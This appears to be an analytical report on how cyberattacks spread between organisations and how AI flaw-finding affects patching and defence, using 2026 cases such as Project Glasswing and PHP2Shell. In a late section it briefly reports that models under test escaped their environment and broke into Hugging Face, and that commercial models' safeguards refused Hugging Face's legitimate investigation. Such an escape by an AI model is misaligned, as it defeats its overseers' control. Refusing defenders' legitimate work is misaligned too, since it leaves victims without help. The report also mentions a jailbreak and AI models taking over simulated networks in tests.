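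*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. A scalable attack, such as a mass email or a self-spreading program, costs hardly any more when it reaches twice as many people, so everyone needs protection from it. When an attack takes work on each target, the criminal also spends effort on the attempts that fail. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even. He must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the people worth attacking as among the rest. For comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, and doctors have had decades to improve the test. Without a sign that good, most of the people worth attacking escape.

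Even a successful break-in may earn the attacker little. Banks can reverse most transfers when they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen password still needs an accomplice to withdraw the money in a way that nobody can reverse. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million.

The objection is strong for ordinary consumers, and probably for many small businesses with little to steal and no important customers, but it is much weaker for suppliers. The marketing firm may name its clients on its website, which gives criminals the visible sign that Herley says they lack. Breaking into the firm can also yield data on the bank's customers, so the possible gain is much larger than the firm's size suggests. A supplier with fairly poor security and a famous client may therefore put others at more risk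 than an obscure supplier with worse security.

The argument has two other limits. It applies only to attackers who want money, and Herley explicitly excludes others, such as governments and people who want to embarrass someone. It also depends on attacks taking human effort, which AI may greatly reduce. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that attackers have so far had more flaws available than people to exploit them.

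### Payments between American banks

In 2020, the five most active banks on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, accounted for about half of what passed through it, according to *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025). If one of them stopped paying, other banks would soon run short of money they had been expecting.

The same economists had already estimated how many other banks an attack on one bank could impair, in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020, revised 2021). Using real payment records, they simulated an attack that left a bank able to receive payments for a day but not send any, so money built up there. They counted another bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves fell far enough below their usual level. When the attack hit one of the top five banks, only 6% of institutions became impaired on average, but these were often very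 large and held 38% of bank assets, excluding those of the attacked bank. Extending the attack from one day to five raised the total shortfall from $122 billion to $1 trillion.

An attacker who knew the system well enough to choose the worst date to hit a particular large bank could do 38% more damage than one without that knowledge. The 2025 study found that an attack in late February or early March 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting financial markets, would have done about 50% more damage than one at other times that year.

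In all these scenarios the critical party is large and central. Its security matters to everyone because so much money passes through it, however well protected it is. Improving security at the worst-protected bank would not reduce the damage from an attack on one of the top five.

Eisenbach and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which a group of small banks impairs a big one. On 9% of days, they found a group of domestic banks with under $10 billion in assets each that could impair at least one of the largest institutions by failing to pay. With a limit of $50 billion, they found one on 40% of days. With the $10 billion limit and the American branches of foreign banks included, the figure was 72%. This is the closest the payments research comes to showing a weakest-link danger. Still, several small banks would have to stop paying on the same day, and the economists picked the groups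 using full payment records, which few attackers would have.

Several banks are most likely to fail together through a shared supplier. In a further simulation, Eisenbach and colleagues cut off all the customers of one technology provider that served several large and medium-sized banks. On average, banks holding 60% of assets became impaired.

### What happened when a bank supplier went offline

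A real attack of this type did less damage. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) studies an attack on a major technology provider that some banks used to send Fedwire payments. The provider shut down its own systems to contain the intrusion, and its customers could not send payments in the usual way for several days. The paper compares these customers with banks that did not depend on the provider, using confidential records of individual payments.

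On the first day, which was the worst, the customers sent 33% fewer payments than the other banks, and 46% less by value. Without backup plans, they would have sent none. They had to switch to Fedwire's other ways of sending payments, which are slower and need more manual work. The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open into the evening. The attack disrupted 0.32% of all Fedwire payments that day, compared with an estimated 0.7% if the customers had not switched.

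Banks with no connection to the provider also suffered, because payments they expected did not arrive. A 1% increase in what a bank normally received from the provider's customers went with a 0.7% fall in what those customers paid it on the first day. Smaller banks with thin reserves tended to borrow from the Federal Reserve, and larger ones borrowed from other banks. The very largest drew on their own reserves. Most then caught up with their own payments in the evening, which largely stopped the disruption from spreading to a third group of banks.

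The result is hard to compare with the simulation's 60%, because one figure measures payments and the other measures the assets of banks that ran short. The real provider's customers were fairly large on average but accounted for a small share of Fedwire payments, because the biggest banks usually connect to Fedwire themselves. The simulation also gave banks no way to work around the failure. Paarporn and Marden discuss networks with alternative routes, where the defender needs only one safe route and the attacker has to break something on every one. An inexpensive manual route, even a slow one, can therefore reduce the failure of a single point to a nuisance.

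Kotidis and Schreft had unusually good data, but on only one event, and they could not reveal the provider's name, the dates or the nature of the attack. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the provider had neglected its security or had faced a very capable attacker. The published version of the paper, Kotidis and Schreft (2025), adds that large banks performed better than small ones. In this case, the weak organisations suffered from the disruption more than they caused it.

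A provider that many firms depend on can still be badly protected. *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings from CyberCube, a company that analyses cyber risk for insurers. Among providers whose failure could cause large losses at many firms at once, about 55% were at high risk, compared with 27% of the 100 largest American banks. This gap is weaker evidence of poor security than it sounds. A firm counts as high risk only if it has a low score for security and a high score for exposure to attack, and the exposure score partly reflects size. CyberCube also works mostly from what it can see from outside, so its ratings leave out how well a firm would cope once an attacker was in.

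Banks could press these providers to do better, but each has some reason to leave the checking to the others. As Kotidis and Schreft note, that temptation is greater when customers can't observe a provider's security, and a provider has less to fear from unhappy customers if changing suppliers is expensive. If one bank's inspection could get a flaw fixed for everybody, inspection is itself a best-shot case.

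Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model institutions that share one AI model and can pass harm to each other. They find that each institution spends too little on prevention when it decides alone, and that the shortfall is proportional to how much of the system its failure would reach. The largest shortfalls may therefore be at central firms that already spend a great deal. The analysis is purely theoretical, with numbers chosen for illustration, and nobody has yet measured the shortfall at a real institution.

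### NotPetya's small beginning

The costliest cyberattack on record began at a small company. In June 2017, attackers hid a destructive program, later known as NotPetya, in an update to the company's accounting package, M.E.Doc, which many businesses in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence. The program spread by itself through the networks of any company that had installed the update, including multinationals with an office in Ukraine. It used a flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier and stole passwords from the computers it infected, so one unpatched machine could let it enter others that were fully up to date.

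Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates without Borders*, compared companies that bought from NotPetya's direct victims with similar companies that did not. They found that the fall in profits grew about fourfold as it passed from the victims to their customers. Customers could lose money without being infected themselves, because a shipping line or a manufacturer could not deliver. Those with few alternative suppliers lost the most. According to Chang and colleagues' summary of the study, the affected customers used up cash reserves and drew on their credit lines.

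This attack involved both kinds of critical party. The maker of M.E.Doc was small, and better security there might have stopped the whole attack, as the weakest-link theory would suggest. But the company was more central than its size suggested, because its update reached a large part of a country's businesses. The fourfold increase came later and resulted from the importance of the firms that NotPetya disabled. If it had reached only companies that were easy to replace, their customers would have gone elsewhere.

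NotPetya was also an act of sabotage, so Herley's argument about profit gives no reason to expect that a similar attack won't happen. But governments don't often release weapons of this kind, and a figure from one extraordinary attack is a poor guide to what an average break-in at a supplier costs its customers.

### Hospitals that share patients or a payment system

Harm can spread between organisations whose computers are not connected. In May 2021 a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them, disabled a group of hospitals in San Diego for about a month. Dameff and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, examined nearly 20,000 visits to two nearby emergency departments that were not attacked, and compared the four weeks before the attack with the four weeks that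 began with it.

The average number of patients a day rose from 218 to 251, and the median time in the waiting room from 21 to 31 minutes. The number who left without seeing a doctor rose from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, presumably because ambulances were taking patients there instead of to the disabled hospitals. This may be the most worrying figure, because delay can cause permanent brain damage in stroke patients. The study did not compare these emergency departments with any in another city, it took place during the pandemic, and it did not establish whether anyone died as a result. But the changes are large, and their timing fits the disruption at the disabled hospitals.

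The disabled hospitals belonged to a large organisation that had many reasons of its own to prevent an attack. In economic terms, a city's emergency care is closer to a total-effort case than a weakest-link one, because each hospital that stays open takes some of the load off the others. The neighbours could not have kept the patients out with better firewalls, and no hospital's effort became worthless because another had done less. Even the smallest rural hospital could be critical, though, if the next one is two hours away.

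The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 harmed far more hospitals at once. The company, which belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth, was processing about 15 billion health care transactions a year, including many claims from hospitals and pharmacies to insurers. When it shut down its systems, many of its customers had no quick way to get paid. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals the following month and reported that 94% had suffered financially and 74% had seen a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. These figures may be too high, because the association was asking the government for relief at the time and hospitals in trouble may have been more willing to answer, but the problem would be national even if the true figures were half as large.

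UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that the attackers had used stolen credentials on a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. The weakest-link model fits what happened inside the company, where one neglected entrance undid the protection of all the others, but it does not fit what happened between organisations. The portal belonged to one of the largest companies in the United States, which could easily have afforded to secure it. Better security at the thousands of small practices that sent their claims through Change would not have kept Change running.

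## Which steps of AI-enabled defence depend on the best effort and which on the worst?

When widely used software has a flaw, someone has to find it, check that it is real and tell the program's maintainers, who then write and release a patch. Every organisation that runs the program has to install the patch and watch for intruders in the meantime. The table applies Hirshleifer's and Varian's cases to these steps by analogy, since they weren't writing about patching, and it isn't based on measurements.

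| Step | Whose effort counts | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Whoever searches best | Best-shot for one flaw, total-effort for all the flaws in a program |
| Verification | Anyone able to reproduce the flaw | Best-shot |
| Private disclosure | The least careful person who knows | Weakest-link |
| Patch writing | The program's maintainers | Best-shot |
| Release | Each distributor, for its own users | Mixed |
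| Installation | Each organisation, for itself | Weakest-link if break-ins spread |
| Detection and response | Security vendors for shared warnings, each organisation for its own network | Mixed |

Patch installation is a weakest-link case only when a break-in at a slow organisation harms others, as when a supplier holds a bank's data. When organisations are linked in this way, their safety from a given flaw depends largely on the best effort until the patch comes out and on the worst effort afterwards. So far, AI has sped up the steps before a patch's release much more than the steps after it.

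### From 23,019 candidates to 97 patches

Anthropic publishes counts for several of these steps, taken from scans of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, states that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% of the assessed flaws to be real and 62.4% to be high or critical.

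Anthropic had reported far fewer to maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes the totals for the same day: 1,596 flaws of all severities reported in 281 projects, of which maintainers had patched 97, or 6%. Among high and critical flaws, Anthropic counted 530 reported and 75 patched, or 14%. These percentages are fairer measures of patching than the 0.4% found by dividing the 97 patches by all 23,019 candidates, because maintainers can't patch a flaw that nobody has told them about.

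Anthropic gave three reasons for these low shares. Many reports were still within the 90 days that finders customarily allow before publishing a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count probably missed some patches. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

Bad reports add to the workload. Between the start of July and mid-October 2026, the security team for PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites, published 15 flaws. In the same period it also dealt with over 100 reports that it rejected as mistaken, had already received from someone else or could not reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a team member has to read each report and try to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict. AI has made reports very easy to write, and most of the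 work involved in a bad one now falls on the reader.

The 90-day explanation is much weaker than it was in May. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 candidates on its dashboard and reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects. It knew of 629 patches, equal to 12% of the reported flaws. Even if all 629 were for flaws reported by May, they would cover only about two-fifths of those 1,596 flaws. The number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled since May, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

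Some of those 5,087 are probably false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside check. The outside firms judged 94.2% of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed to be real, but that figure includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them, which lowered some of the November totals.

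Outsiders could check little of this at first. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, could see only 27 fixed flaws on the dashboard, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 published advisories. Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, which is reasonable but makes early claims hard to test. By November the dashboard described flaws in widely used programs such as the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and PostgreSQL. Schneier's complaint about missing patches has held up better than his suspicion of the data.

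### Firms that fix their own code

Patching goes much faster when the finder also controls the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks using a less capable model. Anthropic attributes the faster patching to these firms not having to wait for volunteers or go through coordinated disclosure. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many flaws the customers found or how serious they were, so the share patched is unknown.

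Mozilla is a better example of a best shot than a company that repairs its own payroll program, because Mozilla's fixes reach most Firefox users through automatic updates, while the company's repair protects mainly itself.

### Can AI write the patches too?

If finding flaws is easy and fixing them is slow, an obvious remedy is to have AI write the patches. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, where teams built systems to find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

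Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are best read as a minimum. But the contest judged a patch mainly by whether it stopped the attack and left the program working in tests, while a maintainer also has to consider how the change will affect everyone else's software.

PHP's maintainers got stuck choosing a repair for one flaw, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), published by the PHP Foundation, which pays some of them. In 2024, a developer repairing something else noticed that a web request that ran out of memory at a particular moment could leave incomplete data behind, which PHP might later treat as valid. The team designed several repairs, but each would have broken existing programs, created new ways to crash a server, or required changes to many add-ons written by others. Nobody yet knew how to exploit the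 flaw, the team made decisions by consensus, and work stalled repeatedly over months. An AI that produced another repair in ten minutes would not have settled which one to ship.

On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security firm Wiz reported another way to exploit it about two weeks later. Fixing it then became the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security. The press called this flaw and a related one PHP2Shell.

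One good team could write the patch for everybody, but it had to find every place in PHP's code where the same mistake occurred. Missing even one would have been a problem, according to Volker Dusch, who coordinated the work for the Foundation (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). Patch writing is therefore a best-shot case among programmers, but the result is only as good as the worst-repaired spot in the code. On 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which was an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

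### Keeping the secret

PHP's maintainers publish source code, but most users get PHP from distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat, which each prepare their own version. The distributors therefore received the patch early, under an embargo, so that their users could update as soon as the flaw became public.

An embargo on a flaw is the clearest weakest-link case in the process, because the flaw stays secret only until the least careful insider leaks it. If fifty organisations know about it and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. Telling fewer organisations would lower that risk, but any distributor left out would have no patch ready for its users when the flaw is disclosed.

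The PHP embargo failed. The catalogue numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online on 20 October, two days before the planned release, and the maintainers brought the release forward to the 21st. Chainguard, one of the distributors, published its patched versions more than six hours early. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, three days before the public leak. The attackers may have heard about the flaws early or found them independently.

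### How a patch can help attackers

Attackers work out what a patch repairs by comparing the old code with the new. If the programmers have added a check, for example, attackers look for an input that the old version would have let through. Attackers without the source code can compare the finished programs. This used to take a lot of skill, but Dusch says that anyone can now do it much faster. WordPress, a popular program for building websites, patched a critical flaw in July 2026, and attackers were probing sites that evening, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026).

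Suppose attackers learn of a flaw only from its patch and need *a* days to build an attack, while an organisation takes *d* days to install the patch. The organisation is then exposed for *d* − *a* days, or not at all if it installs the patch before the attack is ready. The length of this exposure doesn't depend on when the flaw was discovered, so finding the flaw a year sooner makes the exposure start a year earlier but doesn't shorten it.

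In the five-organisation example, suppose the four large firms take 3 days to install a patch and the small firm takes 60. If attackers need 14 days to exploit the flaw, the large firms are safe and the small one is exposed for 46 days. If AI cuts the 14 days to 1, the large firms are exposed for 2 days and the small one for 59. In a weakest-link system, all five are then in danger for 59 days, and the large firms gain nothing by installing the patch on the first day.

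Whether the small firm gains from having the flaw found and patched depends on how likely attackers are to find it themselves. If the chance is 10% a year, the firm's expected exposure without a patch is about 19 days over the next year, which is less than the 59 days with one. Over two years it rises to 72 days, because a secret flaw stays open once an attacker has it. If better models raise the attackers' chance to 50% a year, the expected exposure is about 102 days in the first year alone, and even the slowest installer gains from the patch. These figures don't account for the number of attackers, and a single spy may know of a secret flaw while thousands of criminals can study a patch.

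PHP2Shell suggests that the higher figure may be more accurate. Several teams found the same flaw within two weeks of each other. Their work was not fully independent, because Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme. Still, if several defenders with similar tools could find the flaw that summer, a well-equipped attacker probably could have too.

### How quickly do organisations install patches?

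Some updates now spread very quickly. Web hosts manage their servers with a program called cPanel, which updates itself by default. cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* (2026) says that the company had a fix ready about 28 hours after confirming a serious login flaw, and released the fix on 28 April. Within about two weeks, more than 98% of servers were running an updated version. *The cPanel Situation Is…*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 1,052,657 machines running cPanel, so the remaining 2% would still be about 21,000 machines. Censys had seen 9,595 machines taking part in malicious activity.

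A PHP fix travels more slowly because it has to pass through a distributor, and often another firm that builds on the distributor's version, before a website's owner can install it. Deniz (2026), in *php2shell*, describes updating more than 300 websites within 24 hours. The account promotes the tool that made this possible, but it sensibly stresses that the tool already had a list of which servers ran which version, and that organisations without such a list lose their first day making one.

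Many owners had no official patch to install. PHP's maintainers fixed versions 8.2 to 8.5, but versions 8.1 and older get no official release, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. The maintainers published minimal repairs for three of the older versions, but only as source code, which suits a distributor better than a small business. Website owners also have to update other software, such as add-ons. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* (2026), on sites that run PHP versions past their end of life, found nearly 7.5 million WordPress sites with at least one visible add-on.

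Those who were slow to patch seem to have suffered little harm in October. Large-scale attempts began soon after the release, but an attempt does not always lead to a breach, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* fits what others saw. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoy servers in the following week, but of no real breaches, and thought that none of the publicly available attack programs worked. Somebody had also left $2,000 in Bitcoin on an unpatched server as bait, and it took a researcher about 19 hours to get in. PHP2Shell was unusually hard to exploit, and the next flaw in such widely used software may be easier.

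### Detection and response

An organisation that can't patch in time may still be able to block or catch an attack. PHP's maintainers worked with Cloudflare and other firewall vendors so that rules against PHP2Shell would be ready before the release. One vendor's rule can protect many customers who are slow to patch, so this part of detection is a best-shot case. But such rules don't fully replace the patch, since somebody got past Cloudflare's when it invited the public to try.

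Detecting an intruder who is already inside is a more local job, because it depends on knowing what normal activity looks like in that organisation. A vendor can supply a good model, but somebody at the marketing firm has to connect it to the firm's systems and act on its warnings. Response is also local, because a patch doesn't remove intruders who got in before it was installed. Wordfence therefore told WordPress site owners to review their administrator accounts and recent file changes after updating.

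Good detection can sometimes make up for somebody else's weakness. At one of Anthropic's partner banks, Mythos Preview helped to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The bank's detection served as one of Brooks's inner dykes after the customer's security failed.

### Where the classification breaks down

The division between one patch for everyone and separate installation by each organisation assumes that everyone runs the same software. But a bank's own payment program may exist nowhere else, so finding a flaw in it helps only that bank and those who depend on it, and no patch will come from outside. Each organisation has to find the flaws in such software itself, although AI can make this much cheaper, as the 2,100 patches suggest.

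Old equipment has the opposite problem, because the best-shot step, the maker's patch, may never happen. Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside twelve-year-old home routers, storage boxes and office appliances. Their makers may have stopped issuing updates, which would leave even the most diligent owner with nothing to install. Sanabria rates such equipment as low risk if outsiders can't reach it, so isolating it is often a sensible alternative to replacing it.

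Attackers can exploit configuration errors even when the code has no flaws. Attackers entered Target's network with a contractor's login, and Change Healthcare's through a portal that didn't require a second proof of identity. Patching open-source software would have prevented neither breach. A software maker can help everyone by shipping safer default settings, which is roughly a best-shot effort, but it can't correct settings that customers have already changed.

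### What does an attack cost?

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements have estimated what an attack carried out by AI would cost. Their paper, *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), assumes that a full attack, from first entry to control of a network, uses about 100 million tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. At July 2026 prices, this would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models.

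These prices are per attempt and don't account for how often a model succeeds. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each took over a simulated company network in some of their ten attempts. The estimate for the cheapest models applies their prices to the same amount of text, but doesn't show that they could take over the network.

Even so, the effect on small organisations could be large. Herley's argument that most weak targets escape depends on each attack costing the criminal money. If each attempt costs $5,000 and one in 20 succeeds, a successful break-in has to bring in $100,000 to break even. At $100 an attempt, it has to bring in only $2,000, and many small suppliers are worth that much to a criminal.

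Aldasoro and colleagues are right that costs may favour attackers, because a defender has to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in. They argue that tools that make it cheaper to find that way in could therefore help offence more, even if both sides adopt them equally fast, but this doesn't follow. In Paarporn and Marden's model, where the defender also has to hold every entry point, the chance of staying safe depends on the ratio of the two budgets. If AI makes each side's money go ten times as far, neither the ratio nor the chance changes. AI makes the defender's existing disadvantage worse only if it helps attackers more than defenders, or if it adds entry points.

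There is some reason to think AI flaw-finding helps attackers more than defenders in the short run. An attacker can use a new flaw as soon as the model finds it, whereas a defender has to complete all the later steps, including installing the patch. The number of critical flaws published worldwide rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that the growth of the software industry and of the research community also affects this count. Whatever the cause, more flaws mean more work for the people who install patches, including part-time technicians at small firms, whose hours have not increased.

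### The long run

The main argument for optimism is that developers can use the same models before they release a program. If they fix a flaw then, they need no embargo, users have no patch to install, and attackers have no patch to study. This removes the steps that depend on the worst effort and leaves something close to a pure best-shot case. Anthropic expects this to make software far more secure eventually, but describes the present as a dangerous interim period in which discovery is rapid and patching is slow. Anthropic sells these models, but the reasoning seems sound. Developers also have an advantage over attackers because they can search a new program before anyone else has seen it.

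A good repair to shared code also protects every updated user for as long as the code is in use, whereas a criminal has to spend resources on every attack. If programs contained a fixed number of flaws, defenders could eventually fix them all.

Software may not run out of flaws to fix for a while. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. The older model had apparently missed most of the flaws, and a later model may show that Mythos Preview did too. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the pace of fixes will fall again as the flaws run out. New code also brings new flaws, and old programs stay in use for decades.

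The optimistic case therefore requires developers to search their code before attackers do, with a model at least as good as the attackers'. In the spring of 2026, when Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, Mozilla could do this but most software developers could not.

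## Which organisations have AI-enabled defence and which do not?

To defend itself with AI, an organisation needs permission to use a capable model, money to run it, and staff who can act on what it finds. Most of the public argument in 2026 was about permission, because AI companies and the US government kept changing who could use the strongest models. Permission was an obstacle for large European banks, but a lack of money and staff is probably a bigger one for a small supplier, such as a bank's marketing firm.

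### Who could use the strongest models in 2026?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing. These were 12 named partners, mostly large American technology companies, and more than 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute also had access.

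On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. They included organisations in power, water, health care and communications, sectors mostly missing from the first group. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Anthropic chose them largely for their reach and estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new members were vendors, so a member from the water industry may well be a company that sells software to utilities.

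Choosing members by reach makes sense in a best-shot case, but it leaves out the marketing firm, which could expose a bank's customers even though it has no widely used code. Anthropic itself wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, Glasswing's 200 or so members would be 0.1% of it.

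OpenAI was less selective. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gave specially tuned models to vetted companies and independent security professionals, according to Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. The programme offered GPT-5.4-Cyber and then, shortly after Mythos Preview appeared, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's Daybreak initiative also let selected technology firms, security companies, financial institutions and governments use its latest cyber models to find and fix flaws. The defenders OpenAI accepted were not far behind Glasswing's members. On the AI Security Institute's hardest test tasks, the standard GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, as Aldasoro and colleagues report.

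Access rules then changed several times in a month. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related but more restricted model, because of a reported jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The order limited access to US nationals, and Anthropic suspended both models for all customers to comply. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models the next day. In late June OpenAI reportedly agreed to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models until government testers had cleared them.

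The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, published *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* in July 2026. It describes Glasswing as "effectively halted" and says that Anthropic had revoked European access, which was an accurate snapshot of the second half of June. Its broader warning, that European institutions can't count on early access to future models, has held up better. Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China, and a foreign government can cut off access at short notice. Aspen Digital, a technology-policy programme of the Aspen Institute, says organisations now need plans for losing a model they rely on. This is easier for a large bank, which can keep a second supplier ready, than for a small firm that may struggle to pay for one.

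Permission has been much easier to get since 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

Safeguards can also block defenders. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for others. Hugging Face tried to investigate using frontier models from commercial providers, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests, because requests to analyse an attack look a lot like requests to carry one out. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download), on its own machines. Hugging Face had the engineers and computers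 to do this during an emergency. The marketing firm has neither, so a refusal from a commercial model might have ended its investigation.

### What did European banks miss?

European officials objected within two weeks of the Mythos announcement. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported that on 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, called for all relevant institutions to have access to "avoid competitive distortions". Eight days later, Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026) reported that another Bundesbank official, Theurer, said German banks took the threat seriously but could not test which flaws the model would find without access to it.

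British banks were in much the same position. Rees, who advises the British government on AI, told Reuters that very few banks in the country had Mythos, mainly the British operations of American lenders. A week earlier, the head of one of Britain's largest banks had said that the big British lenders had no timeline for getting it.

By early June Anthropic had offered access to the EU, and OpenAI had given its cyber model to the European Commission. Some European institutions later joined the programmes, though not in every member state. Access for the Commission does little for a bank in Frankfurt, because the Commission's staff can't search the bank's private code.

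These banks could pay for a model and had people to run it, so in the spring they mainly lacked permission to use one. The lack of access was a loss because nobody in Glasswing was going to find the flaws in a bank's private code. But Nagel's remark about competition suggests that some of the concern was commercial.

How long the loss lasted depends on how quickly other models caught up. On 16 November, the European Central Bank (ECB) published *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn et al., 2026). The analysis found that Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests four months after its April release, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Only the most advanced models succeeded on harder tests. The four-month lag is fairly consistent with other estimates. The AI Security Institute judged that GLM-5.2 trailed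 the frontier by four to seven months, and *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) put the usual lag of open-weight models at about eight months.

A bank that could not get an American model in April could download a partial substitute by August. Criminals could download it too, without needing approval from a compliance department. Chinese models are generally much cheaper than American ones, and users can often modify them. Some banks will hesitate to give such a model access to their systems, since Aspen Digital reports worries about supply chains and espionage, and the US government was considering a ban on Chinese open models in July. Wendelborn and colleagues expect defenders to be at a disadvantage, at least in the near term, because they must pay for the best models, follow rules on how to use them, and make decisions more slowly under regulation.

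A head start of four to eight months helps only if the organisation can fix what it finds in that time. Many European banks might have struggled to do so. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the ECB's annual supervisory review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. These lenders are among the largest in the euro area, which the ECB supervises directly. "Deficiency" is a broad term, and a strict supervisor will find one at almost any bank, so the poor scores are stronger evidence of weakness. Some of these banks already had too many problems to manage, and Mythos would have found more.

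### Why does the same tool cost a small firm more?

The ESRB's note describes three asymmetries in the financial sector:

- between jurisdictions, because some countries' institutions get the strongest models and others don't
- between attackers and defenders, because AI lowers the cost of an attack more than it lowers the cost of defence
- between well-resourced institutions and less well-equipped ones.

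The ESRB attributes the gap between institutions to cheaper attacks and uncertain access, which force every institution to spend more on defence. It says the extra spending is a heavier burden on small institutions because part of it is a fixed cost, such as licences for defensive tools, staffing and dealings with regulators. If these fixed costs came to $200,000 a year, they would be 0.02% of revenue for a bank that takes in $1 billion and 2% for a marketing firm that takes in $10 million.

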